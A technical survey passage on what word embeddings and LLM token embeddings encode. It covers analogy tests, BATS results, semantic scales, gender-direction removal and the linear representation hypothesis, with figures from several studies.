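- Over all question types, the nearest-neighbour method scored about 24%, and a method that used the second and third words but not the first scored about 31%. The full method scored 60%.

These figures are for vectors trained with a window of five words on either side. With a window of two, the full method scored only 53%, but the two simpler methods dropped to 11–12%. The vectors trained with the smaller window therefore give better evidence of shared directions, despite the full method's lower score.

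Linzen also reversed the questions. If the differences between cities and their states are all alike, they should work equally well from state to city. Accuracy on these questions fell from 69% to 17%, partly because a state has many cities. If Sacramento and Los Angeles differed from California by the same vector, they would be the same point. But accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, although each country has only one capital. Across the 14 types, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes for the nearest-neighbour method, so much of the effect comes from how densely other words surround each word. A later survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), lists the same weakness, that accuracy falls as the words in a question become less similar.

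It may seem odd that the third word wins so often if a shared direction exists at all. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out why. If all vectors have length 1, "screaming" beats "scream" only if

(debugging − debug) · (screaming − scream) > 1 − cos(scream, screaming)

The squared length of the second difference is twice the right-hand side. If the two differences are about equally long, as Fournier and colleagues found they usually are, the condition simplifies to a cosine similarity between them greater than 0.5. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the average for grammatical inflections is only 0.295, which is too low to pass the test without the ban but well above the average of 0.000 for pairs of randomly chosen words. The differences therefore point partly in the same direction, but neither version of the test measures how closely their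 directions match.

### Relations that fail

The original questions cover a narrow range of relations. The two types about capitals make up 57% of the semantic questions, and vectors do unusually well on them. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which give 99,200 questions.

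Lee and colleagues contrast GloVe scores of 75% and under 30%, but those scores come from different sets of vectors. Gladkova and colleagues tested a single set, which scored 80.4% on the original questions and 28.5% on BATS. Stricter marking can't explain the drop, since BATS accepts several answers where more than one is reasonable.

Gladkova and colleagues give exact scores on each relation for a second set of vectors, which they made by factorising a table of PMI values. These vectors scored 22.1% overall, with high and low scores on the same relations as GloVe.

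| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | Athens : Greece | 77% |
| Regular plural | student : students | 71% |
| Comparative | strong : stronger | 61% |
| Male and female | actor : actress | 25% |
| Thing and colour | blood : red | 18% |
| Exact synonym | sofa : couch | 16% |
| Animal and sound | dog : bark | 3% |
| Verb and -er noun | provide : provider | 2% |
| Noun and -less adjective | life : lifeless | 0% |
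| Animal and shelter | fox : den | 0% |

The field's most famous example comes from the male–female relation, but these vectors gave the right answer to only a quarter of the questions on that relation. Some of the errors again come from clustering. For the colour analogy "cherry is to red as potato is to what?", the answer was typically "potatoes".

Word2vec and similar models fail on word-formation questions, even though adding "-less" or "-er" is about as regular as adding the plural "-s" and anyone who could see the letters would find the questions easy. The models aren't given the spelling of words, so they can answer these questions only if a suffix consistently changes the contexts in which a word appears. The plural seems to do this much more consistently than "-er". Some of the word-formation sets contain mostly rare words, which may lower their scores, but this doesn't explain the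 result for "-er", because those words are about as common as the male–female pairs.

### Clusters and matched pairs

Even when the vector differences within word pairs point the same way, they may not represent the relation between the words. Suppose all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another. The difference from any country to any capital then points in roughly the same direction, including the difference from France to Beijing. The vectors would distinguish countries from capitals without linking each country to its own capital.

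Fournier and colleagues separated these two possibilities by shuffling the pairs. They took the difference between the two word vectors in each true pair, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, and computed the cosine similarities between these differences. They then did the same for wrong pairs, such as France–Beijing and China–Paris. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a randomly chosen similarity from the true set is higher than one from the shuffled set. A score of 0.5 means the differences for true pairs are no more parallel than those for wrong pairs, and a score of 1 means every similarity in the true set is higher than every one in the shuffled set. The results for the Google News vectors on BATS were as follows:

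| Kind of relation | Accuracy with the ban | Accuracy without the ban | Average cosine between differences | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student : students) | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.851 |
| Word formation (usual : usually) | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic (Athens : Greece) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations (sofa : couch) | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.539 |

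For inflection, the differences between wrongly paired words are much less parallel than those between true pairs, so the vectors do have something like a direction from singular to plural. For encyclopedic relations, which include capitals, colours and animal sounds, the true pairs are barely more parallel than the wrong ones. When Fournier and colleagues combined start words from one encyclopedic relation with end words from another, the average cosine rose to 0.260. Most of the agreement in this row therefore comes from clusters. The row averages ten relations, so it may understate how well the vectors capture an easy one such as capitals.

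Removing the ban slightly improves accuracy on encyclopedic relations, probably because several pairs in a relation can have the same second word. If the example is "blood : red" and the question is about another red thing, the right answer is "red", which the ban excludes because it already appears in the question.

The usual test can also rank sets of vectors in the wrong order. Numberbatch, which combines word vectors with an external knowledge base, answers only 36.0% of the inflection questions correctly with the ban in place, but its pairing consistency is 0.924, higher than word2vec's.

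We can use c, the average cosine between differences, to estimate how much of a typical difference lies along the shared direction. Fournier and colleagues show that the average cosine between the differences and their mean direction is √(1/N + (N − 1)/N × c), where N is the number of pairs. For inflection, with N = 50 and c = 0.295, this gives 0.56. Squaring this gives the share of a difference's squared length that lies along the mean direction, roughly 31%. The remaining 69% varies from pair to pair, which fits Karkada and colleagues' finding that verb differences combine a handful of shared directions with what looks like noise.

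### Positions on a scale and human ratings

Analogy questions have one right answer, but many attributes vary by degree. A horse is larger than a dog and smaller than a whale, so a size direction should place it between them. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* by comparing words' positions along such directions with people's ratings.

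To get a scale for size, Grand and colleagues subtracted each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine differences. The inner product of an animal's vector with this average is its predicted size. They made similar scales for 17 features, including danger, cost and gender, and applied them to nine categories, from animals and clothing to world cities and first names. Not every feature makes sense for every category, so they used 52 combinations. For each combination, 25 people rated every item in the category, and most categories had 50 items.

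With GloVe vectors, the median correlation between the predictions and the average ratings was 0.47, and it exceeded 0.5 in 25 of the 52 combinations. The highest correlation was 0.94, for first names by gender. The lowest were −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors. For a typical combination, the predictions matched people's ordering of 65% of item pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

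Disagreement between the raters explains little of the shortfall. Average ratings from two halves of the group typically correlated at 0.94, and adjusting for this raises the median correlation only from 0.47 to 0.52. By that measure, the scales capture about 27% of the variation that people agree on. This is well above zero for vectors that come only from word co-occurrences, but for most features the vectors give only a rough ordering. A few extreme items, such as whales and mice, also raise the correlations. In an earlier version of the work, *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.62 to 0.50 in the combinations that had worked, although people also agreed less about the remaining items.

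Projecting words onto only one end of a scale hardly works. Grand and colleagues tried this with each end separately. For size, they projected words onto the average of "large", "big" and "huge", and then onto the average of "small", "little" and "tiny". The median correlation over all these single-end projections was 0.06. The vector for "large" reflects everything about how people use the word, and "small" shares much of that usage. Subtracting one end from the other cancels what they have in common. So the vectors have a contrast direction for size, but we can't take the vector for "large" as a presence direction for largeness.

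The choice of opposites matters too. In the 2018 version, Grand and colleagues compared each of the nine differences used to build a scale with the average of the other eight. The mean cosine was 0.533, an angle of about 57 degrees, versus 0.095 for differences from another feature. Directions such as "huge minus tiny" and "large minus little" are clearly related but far from identical.

### Removing a gender direction

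If gender had only one direction, deleting that direction should remove gender from the vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) found associations in word2vec vectors that match common gender stereotypes, and proposed algorithms to reduce this bias. The aims included making neutral words such as "nurse" equally distant from "he" and "she", and keeping associations that belong to a word's definition, such as the link between "man" and "father".

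Analogy questions are a poor way to find such bias, as Nissim and colleagues argued in 2020. For the question "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the ban on repeating question words rules out "doctor". The method therefore has to return another word, such as a different profession, even if the vectors associate "doctor" equally with men and women.

The simplest way to remove a direction is to take a vector g of length 1 that points from "she" to "he", and subtract from each neutral word w its component along g:

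w′ = w − (w · g) g

The inner product of w′ with g is zero. If "he" and "she" have vectors of equal length, w′ is equally far from both, so the operation achieves the first aim exactly. But neutral words can still differ along other directions and form clusters that match the old stereotypes. In the following invented example, the first coordinate is along g and the second relates to texts about care or about machines.

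| Word | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.5, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (−0.4, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| engineer | (0.5, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| mechanic | (0.4, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |

All four words are now neutral between "he" and "she". But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", and the second coordinate alone still shows which words used to lean female. A program that uses the vectors, for example to sort job applications, could still learn the stereotype from that coordinate.

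Measurements from the other experiments make such leftovers likely in real vectors. When the differences for a single attribute lie at wide angles to one another, removing one of them leaves a large part of the rest. At a cosine of 0.533, the average for Grand and colleagues' scales, removing one direction eliminates only 28% of another's squared length. The correlation of 0.94 for first names shows that a single direction can be enough to read gender from a vector. Removing that direction would erase gender only if the vector held no information about gender elsewhere, which is a much stronger condition.

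### Several meanings in one vector

All these tests treat a word as having one meaning. But "bank" can refer to a financial institution or the side of a river, and word2vec gives it a single vector because both meanings are spelled the same way. Lower-casing the text creates more of these shared vectors. Grand and colleagues used GloVe vectors trained without capitals, in which the company Apple and the fruit share a vector.

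What happens to the two meanings follows from how the method counts. Suppose that a share α of the uses of "bank" are financial and the rest are about rivers. The word's neighbours are then a mixture of those of its two senses. If M(w, c) again stands for how much more often than chance a word w occurs with a context word c, we get

M(bank, c) = α M(financial bank, c) + (1 − α) M(river bank, c)

This holds exactly for every context word. So if we made word vectors by applying a fixed linear compression to the table of M, the vector for "bank" would be the weighted average of the vectors its two senses would have if each had its own spelling.

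Word2vec's vectors approximate PMI, the logarithm of M, so averaging M over a word's senses does not average their PMIs. Suppose the two senses of "bank" are equally common, and "loan" occurs with the financial sense at 20 times the chance rate and with the river sense at 0.2 times. For "bank" as a whole, the rate is 10.1 times chance, which gives a PMI of 2.31, while the average of the two senses' PMIs is only 0.69. If "shore" has the same figures with the senses swapped, its PMI with "bank" is also 2.31. "Bank" therefore keeps strong associations with both groups of neighbours, although "loan" and "shore" may have little to do with each other.

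A weighted sum can still describe this result, but the weights need not equal the shares of use. If all other context words are neutral, the PMI values for "bank" are 1.67 times the sum of those for its financial and river senses, whereas a plain average would multiply that sum by 0.5. In real text the numbers differ from one context word to the next, so a weighted sum of senses is only approximate.

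Rarer senses have less influence on a word's vector. If only 1% of the uses of "bank" were financial, "bank" would occur with "loan" at 0.4 times the chance rate, so their PMI would be negative and the financial sense would have almost no effect on the vector's position.

Ambiguity also distorts contrast directions. The original analogy test includes pairs such as "walk" and "walks", which can be verbs or nouns. The difference between their vectors mixes the change in verb form with the change from singular to plural, in proportions that vary from word to word. Gladkova and colleagues therefore left out words with more than one part of speech when they chose the grammatical pairs for BATS. They couldn't do the same for the semantic pairs, because common words tend to have several uses. Even "dog" and "cat" have dictionary entries as verbs.

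## What the token embeddings of large language models contain

Word2vec trains only word vectors, whereas a large language model also trains many layers between its input and output embeddings. Those layers can supply information that the embeddings lack, so the patterns from the last section may not hold for these embeddings. Researchers have checked by measuring the embedding tables directly.

### How far apart the vectors are

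In eight models tested, the input embeddings of most pairs of tokens are nearly orthogonal. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew 4,096 tokens at random from each model and compared each one with every other ordinary token in the vocabulary. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.030 for LLaDA 8B, and between 95% and 99.9% of pairs lay within 0.1 of zero. This is evidence against the common claim that embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, so that any two tokens point in roughly the same direction.

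Random directions would give similar numbers. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between random vectors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.020 in Llama 3.1.

The average cosine also measures how much the token vectors have in common. Suppose each vector, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a part that all tokens share and a part of its own. If the tokens' own parts are unrelated, the average cosine equals the fraction of squared length in the shared part. Here that fraction is only 1.6% to 3%, so a typical token vector is 80 to 83 degrees away from the shared direction, and the vectors do not form a narrow cone.

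The claim fits some older models better. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, found average cosines of 0.268 for GPT-2 and 0.415 for BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. By the same calculation, their tokens lie about 59 and 50 degrees from the common direction. Korun used only whole words, while Jia and colleagues included word fragments, but this can't explain the gap, because only 0.12% of pairs in Llama 3.1 have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. Even if all of these were pairs of English words, they would make up only a few percent of the English word pairs. A cone is therefore not a general property of input embeddings, although hidden states could still form one.

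Against this background, a cosine of 0.3 between two tokens is a sign of a real connection, and few pairs reach it. Tokens in Qwen3 8B have an average of 0.4 neighbours that close, while tokens in Moonlight, which are the most tightly grouped among the eight models, have an average of 12.

### Clusters and why they contain opposites

Korun also used k-means to sort the input embeddings of eleven models into 40 clusters each. The method finds 40 centres and assigns each word to the nearest one. Nine of the models were relatives of BERT, and two were versions of GPT-2, which uses the same table for input and output. Removing fragments left between 6,322 and 30,932 words per model, or about 160 to 770 per cluster on average.

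On average, a word's cosine similarity was 0.50 with the centre of its own cluster and 0.29 with the centres of the others. Korun takes this as proof that the clusters are real, but k-means would produce some difference even if the vectors formed no groups. When Korun compared the words in a cluster with one another instead of with the centre, the effect was weaker and often not statistically significant. The clusters seem to be loose regions rather than tight groups of synonyms.

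Human ratings give better evidence that distance reflects meaning. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compared distances between embeddings in Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B with people's ratings of word pairs. Both models have separate input and output tables and published snapshots from throughout training. One set of ratings distinguishes similar words, such as "car" and "truck", from related words, such as "car" and "road". In Pythia's input embeddings, distances correlated at 0.56 with the ratings for similar words but only at 0.21 with those for related words. The figures for GloVe were 0.59 and 0.50. Pythia's input embeddings thus mostly group words that could replace each other, while GloVe's also group words that occur side by side.

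Opposites have nearby embeddings partly because they appear in similar contexts. "Hot" and "cold" both describe water, weather and drinks, and one can usually replace the other without making the sentence ungrammatical or strange. An input embedding affects what the model predicts after the word, and much of what could follow "hot" could also follow "cold". An output embedding affects when the model predicts the word. After "the water was too", both words are likely, so both output embeddings must have a large inner product with the same hidden state.

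Korun tested 231 pairs of opposites. Pairs in the same cluster had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.75, compared with 0.40 to 0.50 for pairs in different clusters. Some difference is inevitable because the clusters group similar vectors. Two vectors with a high similarity can still represent a contrast. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.7, they share a component that accounts for 85% of each vector's squared length, and the other 15% comes from components that point in opposite directions. For "hot" and "cold", the shared component could represent temperature, and the opposite components could represent which end of the scale each word is at.

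The input and output tables can arrange words differently. Papadimitriou and Prince found that both fit the human ratings about equally well, but distances in one table correlate only weakly with distances in the other. The correlation is stronger for common words and peaks after about 15% of training. A contrast direction in the output embeddings, where Jiang and colleagues' proofs apply, may therefore be missing or different in the input embeddings.

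### Scales between opposites

Grand and colleagues placed words on scales between opposites in GloVe. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) did the same in the input embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each of its 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, averages the differences within ten pairs of opposites, scaled to length 1. A word's score on a scale is its cosine similarity with that average.

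They compared the scores with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated the same words, averaging 24 ratings per word on each scale. For the 301 words that had a single token, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales. Versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with up to 72 billion parameters gave somewhat weaker results. These correlations are in much the same range as GloVe's, although the words and scales differ, so the models' extra size has not made the scales in their input embeddings obviously better.

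Many pairs of scales are nearly at right angles, but many others have cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, so the scales are not independent. Scales that line up in the embeddings also tend to go together in people's ratings. For example, people who call something soft also tend to call it kind. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the two measures of similarity correlate at 0.76. Three combinations of scales account for 40–55% of the variation in the words' scores, compared with 11% if the 28 scales were unrelated and equally variable. In all three Gemma models, the combination that accounts for the most variation is close to good–bad.

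Kozlowski and colleagues argue that this overlap is part of the words' meaning, not an accident of storing many concepts in limited space. As evidence, they report that the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20% when they transformed the vectors to have equal variance in every direction. Some of the overlap could also come from the word lists, if the pairs chosen for one scale have connotations related to another.

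When scales overlap, moving a word along one also moves it along the others. To test whether this changes the model's answers, Kozlowski and colleagues shifted the input embedding of a word such as "winter" along one scale by 35% of the vector's length, then rescaled the vector to its original length. They then asked the model whether it associated "winter" more with, for example, "kind" or "cruel". Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made "kind" more likely. The more closely two scales lined up, the larger this side effect was, averaging about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales in the smallest model. The model therefore uses these directions in the input embeddings, but not independently of one another.

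Scales may be clearer in a model's middle layers than in its input embeddings. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the survey comparison with hidden states from the middle layers of two Llama models. To get a word's vector, they averaged over prompts such as "Define the word". The correlations ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8 on 32 scales. This method also works for words made of several tokens, so they could use all 360 words in the survey, whereas the study of input embeddings had to drop 59.

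### Capitals, plurals and other variants

Some tokens, such as "apple" and "Apple", are largely the same word. In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) counted about 24,600 English words with a leading space in GPT-4's vocabulary. Ignoring capitalization reduces these to 17,700, and merging forms such as "walk", "walked" and "walker" leaves 14,300.

Reif and colleagues asked whether one direction separates all capitalised words from their lower-case forms. They subtracted the embedding of each base word from that of its variant and averaged the differences over all pairs of the same type, which gave one offset for capitals, one for the past tense, and so on. They then added the offset to the embedding of a base word, so that "walk" plus the past-tense offset should act like "walked".

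To check this, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a prompt and uses the model's output to interpret the vector. The prompt was a placeholder repeated four times, separated by commas. If the model treats the inserted vector as "walked", it should continue the list with "walked". The test is stricter than the usual analogy test in one respect, because the model is allowed to answer with the base word.

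These are the results for input embeddings in Llama 3 8B. In the middle column, success means that the model gives the right word from the inserted vector's hidden state in at least one of the first ten layers.

| Change | Variant has its own token: input embedding | Same words: early layers | Variant has no token: input embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Noun plural | 92% | 96% | 30% |
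| Past tense | 71% | 81% | 9% |
| Comparative | 40% | 83% | 3% |
| Word formation (walk : walkable) | 31% | 45% | 0% |

Capitalisation corresponds to a shared direction in most cases, even for capitalised words that have no token of their own. That result is based on over 14,000 words, but some of the others are based on very few. The offset for "-ic" worked every time, but only two words with this ending had their own token, so half of the offset that Reif and colleagues tested on each word came from that word itself. As in word2vec's vectors, offsets work much better for plurals than for most kinds of word formation.

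Even so, the variants usually have clearly different vectors. Llama 3's vocabulary builds on GPT-4's, so it too has several entries for "apple". According to Jia and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1, a typical token and its nearest neighbour have a cosine of only 0.32, and for 99% of tokens the cosine is at most 0.68, which is an angle of at least 47 degrees. Unless "apple" is among the remaining 1%, its closest variant is at least 47 degrees away. This is still close compared with two arbitrary tokens, which are typically about 89 degrees apart.

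Variants of a word can also differ in meaning, as "Apple" often refers to the company. A token without a leading space can be part of a longer word, as "ask" is in "task". Reif and colleagues left out tokens without a leading space, so their results don't show whether " apple" and "apple" differ by a shared offset.

The offsets are less regular in models with larger vocabularies. They work best in models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, whose vocabularies contain 8,000 to 10,000 English words, and worse in Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3, which have about 40,000. The decline is stronger in models that use a single table for input and output. Reif and colleagues suggest that a model with a large vocabulary learns each form individually instead of relying on a common pattern. If so, the choice of tokenizer partly determines whether the past tense has a direction in the embeddings.

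The offsets also work in the output embeddings, at least after some training. Reif and colleagues removed about 10,000 word variants from Llama 3's input and output embedding tables and used sums of base words and offsets instead. They trained only the offsets. The average score on nine benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 62.1, but the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 66.5 to 58.2. The published version of *Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2026) adds small trained modules to the model and reports that the approach can free 10–40% of a vocabulary's entries.

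### Tokens with little training

All these patterns must come from training, because the vectors start out random. Each training step adjusts the input embeddings of only those tokens that occur in the current batch of text. Vectors for rare tokens therefore change less often and may keep part of their random starting position.

Papadimitriou and Prince found traces of this even in common words. They divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups of 100 and compared the distances between words in each group at the start and end of training. The original pattern had disappeared completely only in the most frequent group. Most of the other groups kept some correlation with it, and the correlation was stronger for less frequent words. Part of what a researcher measures in an input embedding may therefore have nothing to do with meaning.

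The model also learns the embeddings of rare words later. The overall fit with human ratings stabilizes within about the first 10,000 of more than 140,000 training steps. From step 20,000 on, the pairs that move closest together are almost all rare technical nouns and their plurals. Papadimitriou and Prince attribute this to the model still learning what these words mean, since a singular and its plural mean nearly the same thing. Tokens of similar frequency also gradually move closer together during this time, so two words can be neighbours partly because they are similarly common.

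In the extreme case, a token hardly occurs in training. This can happen because developers fix the vocabulary before training, often using a different sample of text, and a string that is frequent in that sample gets an entry even if the model almost never sees it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) is about detecting such under-trained tokens automatically. The input embeddings of these tokens don't show how the model represents a concept, because the model has had little chance to associate one with them.

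Training changes the output embeddings even of tokens that never occur in the training text. At every step, it lowers the scores of all tokens except the actual next one, which moves each unused token's output embedding slightly away from the hidden states in the training text. Since this happens to all unused tokens, their output embeddings can end up pointing in a similar direction even though the tokens have nothing in common.

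### Spelling

Like word2vec, a language model normally gets no information about a token's letters. Rabe and colleagues tested what happens if the input embedding contains the spelling from the start. They gave each of the 256 possible bytes, which encode characters, its own learned vector. A token's new embedding was the average of its ordinary vector and a scaled sum of the vectors for its first 16 bytes, with each byte's position marked.

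In a model with 918 million parameters, this raised accuracy at counting letters in a word from 12.6% to 27.4%, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither version could spell any word backwards. The baseline's low scores suggest that ordinary training had put little usable spelling information into the input embeddings, though the model may have held some that it couldn't use to count letters.

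Spelling also helped a little with ordinary text. The test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, fell from 2.912 to 2.897. Rabe and colleagues estimate that, across several model sizes, the gain is equivalent to using about 8% more computation. Leaving out the positions of the letters barely changed the result (2.899), so most of the benefit came from information about which letters a token contains.

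### Whether the input embeddings need to contain meaning

Another version of the same model had no ordinary token vectors and used only the spelling of each token. Its loss was 2.915, almost the same as the standard model's 2.912. The standard input table holds about 154 million learned numbers, while the byte vectors that replaced it hold about 400,000.

When input vectors are built from letters, the vector for "cold" is bound to resemble that for "gold" more than that for "hot". The input table cannot record that "cold" and "hot" are both about temperature, so if the model represents this, later layers must compute it. Training therefore puts clusters and scales in ordinary input embeddings when it can, but a model can apparently perform nearly as well without them. However, the evidence comes from a single model of modest size, and its byte vectors were still learned, so they could have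 picked up some associations between letters and meaning. Fixing the input vectors before training would rule this out. The model also kept its learned output table, so the result does not extend to output embeddings.

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) concludes that input embeddings alone don't carry a concept. It tried to make a model write about one word instead of another by adding the difference between their input embeddings during processing. The target word often appeared, but the text around it was confused or still about the original word, and for "airport" the method failed entirely. But Kozlowski and colleagues got predictable changes when they shifted a word's embedding at the input. If the layers change the direction that represents a concept, a difference between input embeddings could fail later in the network even though it was meaningful at the input.

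## Tests of whether a concept is one straight direction

Saying that a model has a gender direction can mean that the vector differences between paired male and female words are parallel, that one inner product is enough to read gender from a vector, or that adding a certain vector makes the model switch from male to female words. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), Park, Choe and Veitch worked out when these three properties occur together and looked for them in Meta's Llama 2. Later work extended their approach from contrasts such as male and female to categories such as "animal", and found concepts that no single direction can represent.

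### Three senses of a linear concept

The starting point is the formula that Jiang and colleagues also used for the last step of a language model:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the final hidden state after the text x, γ(y) is the output embedding of token y, and ∝ means we still have to divide by the total over all tokens. Park and colleagues define a concept by counterfactual pairs, tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because one word can't make both changes.

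Under the *subspace* test, gender has a direction γ_G among the output embeddings if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all other such differences are positive multiples of γ_G, so that they point the same way but can differ in length.

*Measurement.* If that holds, we can read gender from the hidden state. By the same division as in Jiang and colleagues' derivation,

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · γ_G

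where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. A linear probe has the same form, but a trained probe also picks up correlations. If a model's French texts were mostly about men, a gender probe would partly detect French. The direction from word pairs would not.

*Intervention.* To change only gender, we need a vector λ_G whose inner product with γ_G is positive and whose inner product with the direction of every separable concept is zero. λ_G need not be the same as γ_G, the direction we use to read gender. Suppose that in two dimensions the gender direction is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state makes both female and French words more likely. Adding (1, −1) makes female words more likely without changing the language.

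### The causal inner product

The 45-degree angle in this example depends on the coordinates. We can multiply every output embedding by an invertible matrix A and compensate in the hidden states without changing any probability, so training doesn't fix the angle between two concepts. Mu and colleagues' result for word2vec is similar. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. If we treat all choices of A as equivalent, parallel differences are still meaningful but cosine similarities are not.

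Park and colleagues choose the coordinates in which separable concepts are at right angles. In these coordinates, the direction for reading a concept is also the direction for changing it. Finding them by listing every concept would be impossible, so Park and colleagues make an assumption about the vocabulary: if we draw a word at random, knowing its value on one concept tells us almost nothing about its value on a separable one. For instance, learning that a word is French doesn't help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to what they call the causal inner product,

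⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output embeddings over the whole vocabulary. Using it amounts to whitening the embeddings, which means stretching and squeezing the space until they vary equally in every direction.

The assumption narrows the possible inner products but leaves one free number per dimension. The formula sets all of these to 1, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing one set of values over another. Whitening may also discard information. When Kozlowski and colleagues equalised the variance of input embeddings, the embeddings matched human ratings less well.

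### Results for Llama 2

The tests used the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, whose output table has a vector of 4,096 numbers for each of 32,000 tokens. Park and colleagues chose 27 concepts, most of them from the BATS analogy set, and added translations, capitalisation and pairs of common and rarer synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". Each concept had between 4 and 63 pairs. Both words of a pair had to be single tokens, which ruled out "princess" because the tokenizer splits it into "prin" and "cess". Some single tokens are also parts of other words. The French word "est" (east), for example, is the first piece of "estuary", so its vector reflects more than the French word.

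For each pair, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs for the same concept and measured how far the pair's own difference extended along that average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, it extended much further than the differences between randomly chosen words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, for which they had 13 pairs, such as "bus" and "seats", possibly because parts don't differ from their wholes in any consistent way. The difference between "bus" and "seats" includes the change from singular to plural, which has nothing to do with being a part.

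However, a comparison with random words is a weak test. Fournier and colleagues showed for word2vec that separate clusters of countries and capitals are enough to make the differences between them look alike. Repeated words can have a similar effect. If two things are both black, the differences from each thing to "black" have a cosine of about 0.5 even if all the word vectors are random. The result is therefore more convincing for grammatical forms than for capitals or colours.

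The directions also worked for reading and steering. The French–Spanish direction separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the gender direction didn't. To test steering, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT write prompts whose usual next word is "king", then added growing multiples of the gender vector to the final hidden state. For "Long live the", the top prediction changed from "king" to "queen", and "king" soon dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" stayed about the same, so the vector didn't affect capitalisation. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top prediction became "woman", with "queen" second.

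The steering test adds the vector after the model's last layer, so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" change by the same amount for every prompt, and we can calculate that amount from the output table alone. The test therefore confirms the geometry of the table, but it can't show whether the model uses a gender direction in earlier layers.

### From contrasts to categories

Counterfactual pairs don't suit every concept. "Animal", for example, has no natural opposite. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no pairs of tokens, and that one pair can fit several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also neighbouring cards in a deck.

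Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, define a vector for such categories. Adding the animal vector to the hidden state should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between any two animals. This is possible only if all animal words have the same inner product with the vector. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have an inner product of zero. Here is an invented example in three dimensions, with the category vectors animal (1, 0, 0), mammal (1, 1, 0) and bird (1, 0, 1):

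| Word | Vector | Inner product with animal | With mammal | With bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| owl | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| trout | (1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| chair | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector raises the scores of "dog", "owl" and "trout" by 1 each and leaves "chair" unchanged. The mammal vector is the animal vector plus (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to it. Park and colleagues prove that if exact category vectors exist, the vector for a general category is always at right angles to the differences between it and its subcategories' vectors, and to the differences among those subcategories' vectors. The mammal and bird vectors are not at right angles to each other, because both contain the animal vector. The vectors for several alternatives form the corners of a polytope, which for mammal, bird and fish is a triangle.

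One test used Google's Gemma 2B, whose embeddings have 2,048 numbers each, and 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Each noun category's vector was estimated from 70% of its words and checked on the other 30%. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the embeddings were shuffled among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

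This is good evidence that categories have presence directions in the output table, although the test may be too easy. Each category included plurals and capitalised forms, so "dogs" could be held out when "dog" was not. Some of the success could come from similarities between forms of the same word.

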